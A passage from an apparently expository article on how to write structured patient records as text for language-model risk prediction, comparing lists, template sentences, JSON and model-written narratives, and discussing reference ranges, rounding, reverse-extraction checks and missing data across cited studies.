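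Adding units accounted for nearly all of the improvement for the COVID-19 patients, whose records contained 73 laboratory tests, some of them obscure. Reference ranges seemed to matter more in intensive care, where many of the fields were vital signs with obvious units. But only 31 of the intensive care patients died, so each AUROC for that group has a standard error of around 0.05, and the order of the middle rows could easily be due to chance.

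The prompt that Zhu and colleagues use to compare GPT-4 with trained models scored higher than those above, with an AUROC of 0.936 for the COVID-19 patients. It also contained two solved cases, so it is not zero-shot. The group generated these cases from the averages and variances of real survivors and patients who had died, so the prompt drew on outcome data. One case gave the best result for the intensive care patients (0.740) and two for the COVID-19 patients, while three did worse than two in both groups. Because the group chose the number of cases using results from the test patients, the figures for the best settings are somewhat inflated.

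Reference ranges deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the units and ranges, then corrected them against the medical literature. Where they found no published range, they used the 25th to 75th percentile of their own data. Such a range describes hospital patients instead of healthy people, and about half of the results in the data necessarily fall outside it.

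The final prompt still contains several errors. It gives albumin, a blood protein, in g/dL with a range of 3.5 to 5.5, but the example patient's values are around 33, which must be in g/L. Read as g/dL, they are six times the upper limit. The prompt also lists a pH of 6.7 beside a range of 7.35 to 7.45. Few people survive a blood pH that low, but it is ordinary for urine, so the prompt may have paired a urine result with the range for blood. In the intensive-care version, the normal systolic pressure is "less than 120", with no lower limit. A patient in shock with a pressure of 70 would therefore count as normal, although low blood pressure is a major concern in intensive care.

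GPT-4 did better even with these mistakes in its context, which in one way makes the improvement in the table more impressive. The mistakes are still a good reason not to take ranges from a language model. *ChatGPT and reference intervals* found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave varying ranges, and even varying units, when researchers repeated the same question. Ranges also differ between laboratories that use different equipment. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends using the laboratory's own validated test directory and local ranges.

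Expected ranges can also be used to check the data before it goes into a prompt. *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025) includes a prompt for generating a table of expected values for each laboratory code with a language model, based on the hospital's data dictionary. A person can correct such a table once, and a program can then use it to check every record and flag errors such as an albumin of 33 g/dL.

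### Facts and labels

"Systolic blood pressure 148 mmHg" is a measurement. Adding "reference range: below 120" supplies a general standard but leaves the model to infer what the difference means for this patient. "High blood pressure" supplies part of that interpretation, and "dangerously high" supplies most of it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) uses a program that marks a value CRITICAL if it lies outside its reference range or more than two standard deviations from the patient average. The program then adds "elevated" or "low" if the value is up to 30% beyond the limit, and "critically elevated" or "critically low" if it is further out. The upper limit for heart rate is 100, so a rate of 101 is marked CRITICAL, even though many people reach that rate by climbing stairs.

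A rule like this can help a model identify an abnormal value in a long list. But a model asked for the chance of death is likely to treat CRITICAL as a judgement about the patient, although the label only describes how far the value is from a reference limit. If the label raises the estimate, the prediction depends partly on the choice of 30% as the threshold.

Labels also depend on the guideline. A systolic pressure of 148 is stage 2 hypertension in the American scheme and grade 1 in the European Society of Hypertension's, and "grade 1" sounds much milder than "stage 2" for the same measurement. The man's total cholesterol is above the 5.17 mmol/L limit in Zhu and colleagues' list but only "borderline high" in the traditional American categories.

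Replacing a value with its category also discards information. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) predicts fractures from descriptions in which "Osteopenia" replaces the measured T-score, a standard measure of bone density. Osteopenia covers T-scores between −1 and −2.5, so two people at −1.1 and −2.4 get the same label, although the second is close to osteoporosis. Keeping the number, its unit and the laboratory's own reference range, if there is one, avoids this problem. A label can go beside the number if testing shows it helps.

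### Rounding and derived values

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), rounding every value to one, four or eight decimal places did not change the language model's performance. The prompt included labelled training rows, so the task was not zero-shot. Long decimals therefore make prompts longer without any benefit. Zhu and colleagues' example prompt contains a white blood cell count of 3.5700000000000003, where the final digits are an artefact of how computers store fractions.

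How far a value can be rounded depends on its unit. Rounding the man's HDL from 1.1 to 1 mmol/L raises his Pooled Cohort Equations estimate from 22.9% to 24.5%, but rounding it from 42.5 to 43 mg/dL hardly changes the estimate. Keeping the precision that the laboratory reports is therefore better than using a fixed number of decimal places for all fields.

Derived values are calculated from other fields, such as body mass index (BMI) from height and weight, or the kidney filtration rate from creatinine, age and sex. A program should calculate them, because it makes no arithmetic mistakes once someone has checked the formula. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which included calculations such as average arterial pressure, GPT-5 got about 98% right from records written in a fixed sentence pattern, while the weakest small model got 19%. Models can also mix up units. *From Scores to Steps* (2025),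 a study of language models' errors in medical calculations, gives the example of putting a creatinine of 134 µmol/L into a formula that expects mg/dL, where the right input is about 1.5.

A derived value can also be inconsistent with other fields in the record. The example record in Hegselmann and colleagues' paper lists a weight of 1,801 ounces, a height of 70 with no unit and a BMI of 18.7. If the height is in inches, the BMI should be about 16.1, which is well into the underweight range, while the recorded value is just above it. Perhaps the three values come from different dates, because the researchers kept the most recent entry for each code separately. Calculating BMI from a height and weight taken at the same visit would prevent this mismatch.

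### Choosing among repeated measurements

The invented row has one blood pressure reading, but most patients with hypertension have many. Suppose this man's last three annual readings were 131, 139 and 148. Another man with the same row might have had 165, 156 and 148. A text with only the latest reading describes them identically, and the Pooled Cohort Equations give both a risk of 23% from that reading. Averaging the three readings gives 21% for the first man and 25% for the second, even though only the first man's pressure is rising.

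Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the whole series and compared two ways of arranging it. The by-visit prompt lists every test for the first visit, then every test for the second, and so on. The by-feature prompt names each test once and puts all its values after it, as in "Systolic blood pressure (mmHg): 131, 139, 148". The by-feature prompt had an AUROC of 0.623 against 0.579 for the COVID-19 patients and 0.608 against 0.576 in intensive care, but both gaps are small for groups of this size. It was also 44% and 38% shorter, respectively, in tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge. This reduction is more certain because it comes from naming each test only once.

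A hospital record with thousands of entries may not fit in a prompt. To stay within 8,192 tokens, Hegselmann and colleagues kept one value per code. Their average AUROC over 15 tasks was 0.769 with the most recent value and 0.721 with the first. The gap was larger for predicting abnormal laboratory results (0.842 and 0.715), as one would expect if the latest result is the best guide to the next. Adding dates to the most recent values did not improve the average (0.765). When Gupta and colleagues removed the text giving the time between events, the AUROC for death in intensive care stayed at 0.887. Both groups trained a model on outcomes and kept the events in a consistent order, so a zero-shot prompt that mixes old and new readings could still need dates.

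A middle course is to summarise the series. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) describes instructions, written by a language model, for preparing records to predict new hypertension. They group blood pressures into the last 30 days, the previous five months and anything older, then compute the count, mean, median, spread, minimum and maximum for each period, as well as the recent trend. The prepared text gave better predictions than plain text with each of several models used to convert text into inputs for a trained classifier. The instructions also convert units and assign American blood pressure categories, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the summaries. For the man with readings of 131, 139 and 148, a summary could be as short as "systolic pressure 148 mmHg, up from 131 two years ago".

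## Choosing the form of the text: lists, template sentences or written narratives

Once a program has the right words, units and readings for the invented man, it can use fixed patterns to write his eight values as a list, a string of sentences, a block of data or a paragraph that reads like a doctor's note. Some researchers have a language model write the paragraph instead, which introduces errors that the other forms don't have.

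### Four ways to write one patient

A list gives each field its own line:

> - Age: 58 years
> - Sex: male
> - Systolic blood pressure: 148 mmHg
> - Total cholesterol: 5.9 mmol/L
> - HDL cholesterol: 1.1 mmol/L
> - Smoking status: current smoker
> - Takes blood-pressure medication: yes
> - Diabetes: no

A few lines of code can write a list like this for every patient in a database. A few more can read it back, because the field comes before the colon and the value after it. Anyone who doubts a prediction can therefore compare the text with the database row. The main problem with lists is vague labels, which have no surrounding sentence to explain them. A list can also name a test without giving its result. The sample record in Hegselmann and colleagues' 2025 study of record encoders has lines for glucose, creatinine and sodium but no values, so a model can learn only that someone ordered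 the tests.

Template sentences come from a fixed pattern into which a program inserts each value. The simplest pattern is the same for every field:

> The age is 58 years. The sex is male. The systolic blood pressure is 148 mmHg. The total cholesterol is 5.9 mmol/L. The HDL cholesterol is 1.1 mmol/L. The smoking status is current smoker. The blood-pressure medication is yes. The diabetes is no.

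A generic template such as "The [field] is [value]" takes almost as little work as a list and is just as easy to trace back to the record. It also keeps the wording constant, so only the values differ between records. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* used a single fixed template in its tests for this reason. But a generic template can produce poor English, such as "The diabetes is no". A handmade template can produce "He does not have diabetes", as in the first rendering of this patient, if somebody writes a phrase for every possible value of every field.

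The typical error is then a phrase that states the opposite of the recorded value. *LLM4CKD* (2026), which compares lists with sentences for kidney disease screening, gives a short example of each. The list has "History of diabetes: No", but the sentences meant to express the same information include "The patient has diabetes." This is probably just a mistake in the illustration, though in a working program it would do as much harm as misreading the diabetes code.

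JSON is a format that programs use to exchange data:

```
{"age_years": 58, "sex": "male", "systolic_bp_mmHg": 148,
 "total_cholesterol_mmol_L": 5.9, "hdl_cholesterol_mmol_L": 1.1,
 "smoking_status": "current", "takes_bp_medication": true,
 "diabetes": false}
```

Hospital software can often export JSON directly, so this form may take no work at all, and any programming language can read it back exactly. A raw export is rarely as tidy as this example. It tends to contain internal codes and identifiers, and it repeats every field name for every reading, which makes the prompt long. A table names each column once and so suits repeated measurements better:

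| Reading | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Total cholesterol (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 131 | |
| Last year | 139 | |
| Now | 148 | 5.9 |

In a long table, a value can be hundreds of words away from its heading, and most of the cells may be empty. Researchers have tried many table formats. *Large Language Models(LLMs) on Tabular Data* (2024), a survey, cites work in which GPT models understood tables better in HTML or XML, but that work tested question answering and fact checking, which are very different from estimating risk.

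The fourth form is a generated narrative, a case description that a language model writes from the record. Here is an invented one:

> This 58-year-old man has hypertension that remains poorly controlled despite medication, with a systolic pressure of 148 mmHg. His total cholesterol is 5.9 mmol/L and his HDL cholesterol is 1.1 mmol/L. He continues to smoke. He has no history of diabetes.

All eight values are present and correct, but the paragraph adds claims that are not in the row. The row has no diagnosis of hypertension, and doctors also prescribe blood-pressure drugs for heart failure and to prevent migraine. "Poorly controlled" is a judgement based on one reading. "Continues to smoke" suggests that someone has told him to stop.

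Having a language model write the narrative takes at least one extra request per patient, and repeating the request may produce a different paragraph. The values are also hard to trace back to the record, because they have no fixed place in the text. A template written by hand avoids these problems and can produce prose that reads almost as well, so wanting natural sentences is not enough reason by itself to have a model write them.

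### TabLLM's nine forms

The best-known comparison of these forms is *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022). The study wrote out rows from nine public datasets, only some of them medical, and put a question after each row, such as whether the person had diabetes. It used T0, an open model with 11 billion parameters. The score came from comparing the probabilities T0 gave to the possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", rather than from asking it for a percentage.

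Two of the nine forms were the list and the template with sentences like "The age is 58". A language model wrote the text for three others, and the remaining four were lists deliberately damaged or shortened to show what the model relied on for its predictions. The table gives the zero-shot AUROC of seven forms on the two disease datasets. One dataset covers 768 women of Pima Indian heritage, and the task is to identify those with diabetes. The other covers 918 heart patients, and the task is to identify those with coronary artery disease.

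| Form of the text | Diabetes | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| List | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Text written by GPT-3 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Text written by T0 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Text written by a small table-to-text model | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| List of values without names | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| List with the names swapped around | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Template sentences also had the best zero-shot average across all nine public datasets. The researchers think this is because sentences are closer than lists to the text T0 was trained on. However, the advantage is small. On the diabetes data it was 0.04, less than the scores' standard deviation of 0.06 across five repeats with different test patients.

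The heart column is almost no help in comparing forms, because every score is close to chance and the list with the wrong names beat the list with the right ones. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that patient selection may explain the low scores, since everyone in the heart data was a candidate for a heart procedure. They also note that T0's training tasks contained no medical data. Current models have been trained on far more medical text, so the low scores are out of date.

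The comparison also put the sentences at a slight disadvantage. In the printed diabetes example, the list gives a diastolic pressure of "64 mmHg", while the template sentence gives only "64". The sentences still did slightly better, which suggests that T0 made little use of the units.

The differences between forms shrank quickly once the model was trained on known outcomes. After the researchers fine-tuned T0 (continued its training) on eight labelled examples, sentences and the list performed equally well on average. On the heart data, both reached 0.87 with 16 patients. Even the lists with swapped names caught up after a few hundred examples. The form of the text therefore matters mainly for zero-shot prediction, where the model has no labelled examples to correct its misreadings.

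Hegselmann and colleagues also tested T0 on records from a large American health insurer, predicting surgery, hospital admission and, among people over 70, death. The list slightly outperformed the sentences on all three outcomes. T0's input was limited to about 400 words, so the researchers had to choose which of a patient's diagnoses and procedures to include, and that choice mattered much more than the form. For death, the zero-shot AUROC was 0.67 with each patient's most frequent conditions and 0.55 with the least frequent entries, compared with 0.59 for age, sex and race alone. Replacing the names of the conditions with lay terms or medical jargon changed the AUROC by 0.01 at most.

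The model-written texts did worse than the templates overall, and the examples in the paper's supplement show why. GPT-3 gave one heart patient's cholesterol as "247 mm/dl", a unit that doesn't exist. T0 left the cholesterol out. The small table-to-text model wrote "The Serum cave has a cave of 247." In another dataset, a blood donor's record had no age or sex but listed 23 months since the last donation, and GPT-3 described the donor as a 23-year-old man. These models are four years old, and today's write far better prose, which makes their mistakes harder to spot than garbled text like the cholesterol sentence.

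### Later comparisons

Later studies put the language model to different uses, and the form of the text does not matter equally in all of them.

Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on heart records in *XAI4LLM*, without training it on them. The 920 records probably come from the same hospitals as TabLLM's heart data. The researchers sent each patient's values either as a series of short messages, partly in codes ("Chest Pain Type: 3"), or as a single narrative with the codes in words ("non-anginal pain"). Without examples or hints, GPT-3.5 classified 57.6% of the test patients correctly from the messages and 66.0% from the narrative.

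The test set had only 92 people, so the difference is about eight patients. The narrative also differed in three ways, using sentences instead of fields, words instead of codes and one message instead of many. Any of these could explain the gain, but the switch from codes to words is the most likely cause, given how much performance drops when the codebook is missing.

Neither arrangement worked well. Fifty-one of the 92 patients had heart disease, so always answering "disease" would have been right 55.4% of the time. The study highlights a zero-shot F3 score of 0.921, which came from prompts that also listed the fields that were most important in a trained model. F3 penalises missed cases much more than false alarms, and always answering "disease" would have scored 0.926. The best trained model, XGBoost, classified 90.2% of the patients correctly.

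Fadlon, Dov and colleagues (2025), in *Decode Like a Clinician*, instead fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on hospital records to predict a combined outcome that included death and a stay of more than 15 days. They compared a technical wording, such as "Hemoglobin at t=12: 13.2", with a descriptive wording that put the same result in a full sentence. They also grouped the values either by measurement or by time period. The table gives the AUROC for hip fracture patients in Tel Aviv and for patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database.

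| Grouping | Wording | Tel Aviv | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| By measurement | Technical | 0.778 | 0.849 |
| By measurement | Descriptive | 0.775 | 0.845 |
| By time | Technical | 0.779 | 0.897 |
| By time | Descriptive | 0.774 | 0.904 |

Rewording the text changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 and usually lowered it. Grouping by time raised it by about 0.05 in MIMIC-IV but did not raise it in Tel Aviv. Most of that gain came from predicting heart failure, which only the MIMIC-IV outcome included. Zhu and colleagues instead found that GPT-4 did slightly better when all the values of one test were grouped together, so neither grouping is best everywhere.

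Fadlon and colleagues also prompted a medical model, Me-LLaMA, zero-shot. When the prompt included only the latest value of each measurement, the model's AUROC was 0.58 in Tel Aviv and 0.62 in MIMIC-IV. With six dated groups of readings, it rose to 0.66 and 0.68. The arrangement seems to matter more without training, although the longer text also contained more information.

In a sensible compromise, Fadlon and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write descriptive sentences for each measurement according to its level of risk, then used a program to insert each patient's values. A person can read a few dozen such sentences, but not thousands of separate narratives. Someone does need to read them, because the paper's sample text includes "Blood pH is normal at 7.25", when the normal range is 7.35 to 7.45 and a pH of 7.25 is a sign of serious illness. The program will repeat this mistake for every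 patient with a similar value, but correcting the sentence once fixes it for all of them.

Hegselmann and colleagues' 2025 study used the language model only to turn each record into numbers (an embedding) for a trained classifier. The text was a plain list of descriptions, one per line. The average AUROC of 0.769 on the 15 Stanford tasks matched that of a model built specially for hospital records. A plain list is therefore enough when a classifier can learn from outcomes, but this doesn't show whether it is enough for zero-shot prompts. The language model took nearly 22 hours to encode all the examples, while the specialised model took six minutes. A conventional method that counted the codes in each record did slightly better than both (0.777).

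Two further comparisons test how well models find facts in a record, which they must do before weighing them. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) prompted five open-weight models to reconcile medication lists for 200 synthetic patients, with the records presented as JSON, a table, a narrative or a timeline. For Mistral-7B, the narrative beat raw JSON by 19 points on the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. For the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, raw JSON was best, scoring 0.996 out of 1. Larger models apparently handle the brackets and field names that cause errors in smaller ones.

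Lovón-Melgarejo, Mouysset and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Abilities to Understand Tabular Electronic Health Records*, prompted two 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about patients. Llama 2 did best with descriptions that a language model had written to fit the question. Meditron, a version of Llama 2 with extra medical training, did best with template sentences. Including all the fields in the prompt, rather than a random 60% of them, improved results by up to 26.79%. The abstract attributes this improvement to good choices of both fields and format, but both sets of prompts used template sentences, so the figure measures the effect of missing information, not format.

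For zero-shot risk estimates from large current models, the evidence doesn't show that a list, template sentences or tidy JSON is clearly more accurate than the others. Small models seem to do better with sentences. Where accuracy doesn't settle the choice, traceability should, which favours a list or a template that a program fills in. *From Many to Meaningful* (2026), which screens for kidney disease zero-shot, uses a list partly because it keeps the boundaries between fields clear. A clinic should keep the form it chooses, because changing it, like reordering the fields, can alter the estimates.

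### 1,190 generated narratives

Jeba Maliha and Md Rafiul Kabir of Central Michigan University have done one of the few studies that measure how often generated narratives are wrong. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, they started from 1,190 heart disease records with 11 fields each. For every patient, they sent a language model the raw numbers and asked for a one-line summary. They then used the summary to request a paragraph in the style of a clinical report. A third request had the model compare the paragraph with the record and correct it, and a fourth had it extract the 11 values from the corrected paragraph, so that a program could compare them with the originals. This comes to about 4,760 requests before anyone predicts anything. (Their code also included a program that wrote the one-line summary without a model, as a backup for failed requests.)

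The consistency score of a narrative is the percentage of fields that match. The average was 94.61%, but only 539 of the narratives (45.3%) had no errors, even after the model had corrected its own work.

With 11 fields, one wrong field gives a score of 10/11, or 90.9%, and two give 81.8%. Maliha and Kabir report that 1,135 narratives scored 90% or more, so each of these had at most one mismatch.

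| Mismatched fields | Score | Narratives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 539 | 45.3% |
| One | 90.9% | 596 | 50.1% |
| Two or more | 81.8% or less | 55 | 4.6% |

Half of the narratives therefore had one field wrong. The average even fixes the number in the last row. If all 55 of those narratives had exactly two mismatches, the total would be 596 + 110 = 706 out of 13,090 fields, and:

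$$1 - \frac{706}{13{,}090} = 94.61\%$$

One more mismatch would have lowered the average to 94.60%, so no narrative had three. If the mismatches had been spread randomly across the narratives, about 140 narratives would have had at least two, and about 20 of those would have had at least three. The pattern looks more like the same field being wrong in roughly half of the records.

The chest pain field is a likely source of error. The example narrative in the paper describes a 48-year-old woman with chest pain "classified as type 4, indicative of typical angina". Maliha and Kabir list the four categories in the order typical angina, atypical angina, non-anginal pain and asymptomatic, which would make type 4 asymptomatic. Nazary and colleagues pair type 3 with non-anginal pain, which fits the same order. If this order applies, the narrative describes a woman without chest pain as having the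 symptom that most strongly suggests coronary disease.

The consistency score might not catch this. The narrative still contains "type 4", so a model that extracts the codes can copy the 4, which matches the record even though the words beside it are wrong. Using the same model to write the narrative and extract the codes has a similar weakness. If the model misreads 4 as typical angina, it will make the same mistake in both steps and end up with the right number. Some mismatches, however, may come from the extraction rather than the narrative, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than the score suggests.

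The prompt for the narratives told the model to include every variable exactly as given and not to "introduce additional medical assumptions". The paper's example narrative breaks this rule several times. It describes a blood pressure of 138 as slightly elevated, a cholesterol of 214 mg/dL as an additional risk factor for coronary artery disease, and diabetes as no immediate concern. The diabetes remark is based on a field that records only whether fasting blood sugar was above 120 mg/dL, but a value of 115 is already above normal. The example also covers only six of the 11 fields. The paper may have printed only the beginning, but the prompt did limit the model to 100 words.

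Such remarks matter because the narrative goes to a model that must decide whether the patient has heart disease. Maliha and Kabir tested GPT and Gemini on 30 patients, half of them with the disease. Zero-shot, GPT was right about 20 of them (66.7%) and Gemini about 18 (60.0%). Both models found 14 of the 15 sick patients, but GPT answered "disease" for 23 of the 30 patients and Gemini for 25. Narratives full of phrases like "additional risk factor" could push a model that way. However, GPT-3.5 also leaned towards "disease" when Nazary and colleagues gave it bare numbers, so the narratives may not be the cause.

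GPT was tested on only 30 patients, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is wide, from about 49% to 81%. Maliha and Kabir's best conventional model, a random forest, was 92.8% accurate on a larger test set of 238. They also had one-line summaries for the same patients GPT was tested on but report no predictions from those summaries, so the study can't show whether the narratives led to better predictions.

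Prose does not protect privacy in the way Maliha and Kabir claim. They still prefer language models for real clinics because, they argue, the model reads a description and nobody has to share exact laboratory values or blood pressures. But their prompt required exact values, and their example narrative contains the woman's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The consistency score works only because a model can recover the numbers from the text, so a more faithful narrative is less private. The raw numbers had also already gone to a language model in the first request. A hospital can protect its patients' data by running an open-weight model on its own computers, and then the form of the text makes no difference to privacy.

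### Checking narratives by reverse extraction

Anyone who uses generated narratives should still do reverse extraction. The following procedure is Maliha and Kabir's version with a few changes.

1. Test the extractor on text without errors. Write the same patients out as template sentences, have a language model extract the values and compare them with the database. Any mismatch here is the extractor's own mistake, which gives a baseline for the later results.
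2. Give the extractor the narrative without the record, along with the names of the fields, their units and the permitted categories in words. Use a different model from the one that wrote the narrative, and allow "not stated" as an answer so that the extractor doesn't have to guess.
3. Ask for the answer as JSON. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, compared JSON, YAML and XML output from small models reading clinical notes, and programs could read the JSON most reliably. Reliability fell with longer documents.
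4. Have an ordinary program compare each value with the record. Categories should match exactly, and each number should match to the precision of the original.
5. Ask separately for every statement in the narrative that doesn't correspond to a field. Comparing fields can't find additions, because the extractor looks only for the fields on its list.
6. Replace each narrative that fails with template sentences, and report the share of narratives without any error as well as the average score.

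Step 4 differs from Maliha and Kabir's rule, which accepted any number within 0.5 of the original. That tolerance is strict for a blood pressure of 148 but much too loose for small values. It would accept an HDL of 0.7 mmol/L in place of the invented man's 1.1, which would raise his Pooled Cohort Equations risk estimate from 23% to 31%.

The invented narrative about him shows why step 5 is necessary. An extractor would find his age, sex, blood pressure, both cholesterol values, smoking, medication and diabetes status, and a program would score the paragraph eight out of eight, but the prompt would still describe his hypertension as "poorly controlled".

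## Handling fields that are missing or left out

The invented man's row has a value in all eight columns, but many real rows are incomplete. A language model still returns an estimate when a field is empty. How far to trust that estimate depends on why the value is missing and how the prompt handles the gap.

### Four situations that look alike

The man's diabetes code is 0, which appears in every prompt so far as "does not have diabetes". That wording is justified only if somebody checked whether he has it. At least four different histories could lead to that wording, or to a prompt that leaves diabetes out.

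| Situation | What happened | Accurate wording | His Pooled Cohort Equations risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded negative | A blood test ruled diabetes out | "No diabetes" | 23% |
| Never measured | Nobody has tested him | "Diabetes: not tested" | 23% or 40%, and nobody knows which |
| Withheld | The clinic has his result, but the prompt omits it | "Diabetes: result not included" | 23% or 40%, and the clinic knows which |
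| Guessed | Nobody has tested him, and a program enters "no" because most people don't have diabetes | "Diabetes: not tested, assumed absent" | 23%, possibly wrong |

The best risk estimate for an untested man is the average of the risks with and without diabetes, weighted by how likely each is. If one in ten men like him has diabetes, his risk is 0.9 × 22.9% + 0.1 × 39.5%, or about 25%. Because diabetes is fairly uncommon, this is close to the 22.9% risk for a man with a negative test. The gap would be much larger for a risk factor that half of all patients have.

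This confusion often starts in the database. A table built from diagnosis codes has a 0 for diabetes wherever nobody has entered the code, whether or not anyone has checked for the disease. A program that writes each 0 as "no diabetes" then presents missing information as a medical finding.

Guessed numbers are harder to spot than guessed categories. If the man has never had a cholesterol test, a program might fill in the median values from Han and colleagues' UK Biobank sample, 5.7 mmol/L for total cholesterol and 1.4 for HDL. Both are ordinary values, and nothing in the prompt would show that they aren't his. His estimate would fall from 23% to 19%, below the 20% threshold.

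Whoever writes the prompt may withhold a field, usually to save space or protect privacy. The model can't distinguish a withheld result from a test that nobody ordered. If it treats the missing result as evidence that the patient's doctor saw no reason for the test, its risk estimate will depend partly on the prompt writer's decision to leave the result out.

### When a gap is informative

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Hospital doctors tend to order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, doctors order the test for 200, of whom 40 die (20%). Among the 800 without a test, 16 die (2%). We can therefore learn a good deal about a patient's risk from whether they had the test, even without knowing the result.

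This is informative missingness. Write Y for the outcome, X_obs for all the values in the record and M for the pattern of which fields have a value. Missingness is informative when

$$P(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}}, M) \neq P(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}})$$

Two patients with otherwise identical recorded values can have different risks if one had a test that the other didn't. The timing of tests can also be informative. *MILM* (2026), which applies language models to irregular hospital measurements, gives the example of laboratory tests that become more frequent as a patient gets worse.

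*Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) examines 707 primary care patients in the United States. All of them had a blood pressure reading and all but two had a body mass index. Albumin was missing for 21%, haemoglobin A1C (a measure of average blood sugar over about three months) for 57%, and some specialised tests for more than 99%. Among the patients who had an A1C result, the median was 5.7%, the American threshold for prediabetes. Doctors mostly test people they have some reason to test, so copying that median into the other 403 records would place many probably healthy people at the threshold.

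A gap that correlates with the outcome isn't always informative in this sense, because something else in the record may already explain the correlation. The heart attack study by Zhi and colleagues has an example, though they don't discuss it. Their table of participants lists 34 people on blood-pressure medication as 38.6% of those who later had a heart attack, which is correct only if the total is 88, the number of women in that group. The list of medicines also includes hormone replacement therapy and the contraceptive pill, so the researchers probably used the version of the question that UK Biobank put to women. The men would then have no medication data.

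In that sample, 57% of the men and 30% of the women went on to have a heart attack. "Medication unknown" would therefore look like a strong warning sign, although it only means that the person is a man, which is already in the prompt. A man who takes blood-pressure tablets would get a prompt that reads as if he took none.

Doctors may skip a test because the patient seems well, but a test may also be missing because the patient died within the hour, could not afford it or never came to the clinic. Whether a missing test is reassuring depends on the hospital and the test.

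Researchers who train their own risk models handle this with missingness indicators, which are extra columns holding a 1 where a value is absent and a 0 where it is present. The model then learns from the training data whether absence raises or lowers the risk. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into a large vein), found that indicators generally had better discrimination and calibration than filling in the missing values. But indicators rely on testing habits staying the same. If the imaginary ward started giving everyone a lactate test on admission, a model trained on the old records would treat each new patient as someone whose doctor was worried.

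A zero-shot prompt includes no example patients from which the model could learn what a missing test result means. The model can only draw on what its training text contains about why doctors order tests, and little of that text is about the hospital that produced the records.

### Deleting fields from complete records

Han and colleagues tested GPT-4 with fewer fields on the UK Biobank participants from the main experiment and called its performance robust. They report both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well the highest scores pick out the people who have an event. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.066, the share of participants who had an event.

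| Fields in the prompt | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.725 | 0.145 |
| Cholesterol values and triglycerides left out | 0.722 | 0.141 |
| Blood pressures and body mass index left out | 0.715 | 0.134 |

Han and colleagues write that they "initially" excluded the laboratory values and "subsequently" omitted the physical measurements, so it is unclear whether the prompts in the last row also lacked the cholesterol values. If they did, GPT-4 reached 0.715 with only age, sex, diabetes, hypertension and smoking. If not, it still had nine fields, and the result is less impressive.

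Either way, GPT-4 kept most of its ability to rank people by risk. This is useful for a clinic that has no laboratory results yet, but it is not enough to show that GPT-4 copes with missing data.

In Han's test, the researchers deleted the same fields from every patient's record. In a clinic, one patient may lack a cholesterol value and another a blood pressure reading, so the model must rank people whose prompts contain different facts. A model that scores short prompts lower than long ones would rank patients well in Han's test but badly in the clinic.

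The deletions were also unrelated to the patients' health. The group had initially excluded everyone with real gaps in their records, so GPT-4 never received records whose missing values could have been informative.

Much of GPT-4's risk ranking probably came from fields that stayed in the prompt, such as age and sex. Men made up 18% of its low-risk group but 65% of its high-risk group. Removing the blood pressures also left the "hypertension" field in place, so GPT-4 lost the exact readings but still had the diagnosis.

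AUROC and AUPRC would not change if the estimates rose uniformly, even if the rise put many more people above the 20% threshold. To show that a prompt copes with missing fields, researchers would also need to compare the average predicted risk and the number of people above the threshold before and after fields are deleted.

Missing information can do more harm in other tasks, such as diagnosis. *MedClarify* (2026) hid one category of information at a time, such as laboratory tests, imaging or past medical history, from written cases that Llama 3.3 had to diagnose, and the model's accuracy fell. A diagnosis can depend on a single scan, whereas ten-year cardiovascular risk depends on several factors that tend to occur together, so the others partly make up for a missing one.

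Zhi and colleagues supplied information in steps instead of deleting it. In the first message, they gave basic information, symptoms and medical history, and asked for a heart attack risk from 0 to 10. They added smoking and drinking in a second message and family history in a third, asking for a revised score each time.

| Information so far | ChatGPT, AUROC | GPT-4, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information, symptoms and medical history | 0.56 | 0.61 |
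| Smoking and drinking added | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Family history added | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Everything in one prompt | 0.62 | 0.69 |

By the third message, GPT-4 had the same kinds of facts as in the single prompt, but it did much better when it received them together, so missing information can't fully explain its poor results in the upper rows. The revised risk scores may have stayed close to the first one. In the example conversation, a 59-year-old woman with a cholesterol of 8.0 mmol/L gets a 6, then a 5 after she mentions that she has never smoked and drinks little, then a 6 after she describes her parents' illnesses. Scores that move by one point on so short a scale leave many patients tied, which limits how well the scores can rank them.

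Given this result, it is probably better to write a new prompt with the complete record than to send a follow-up message when a missing value arrives late.

### Marking the gap

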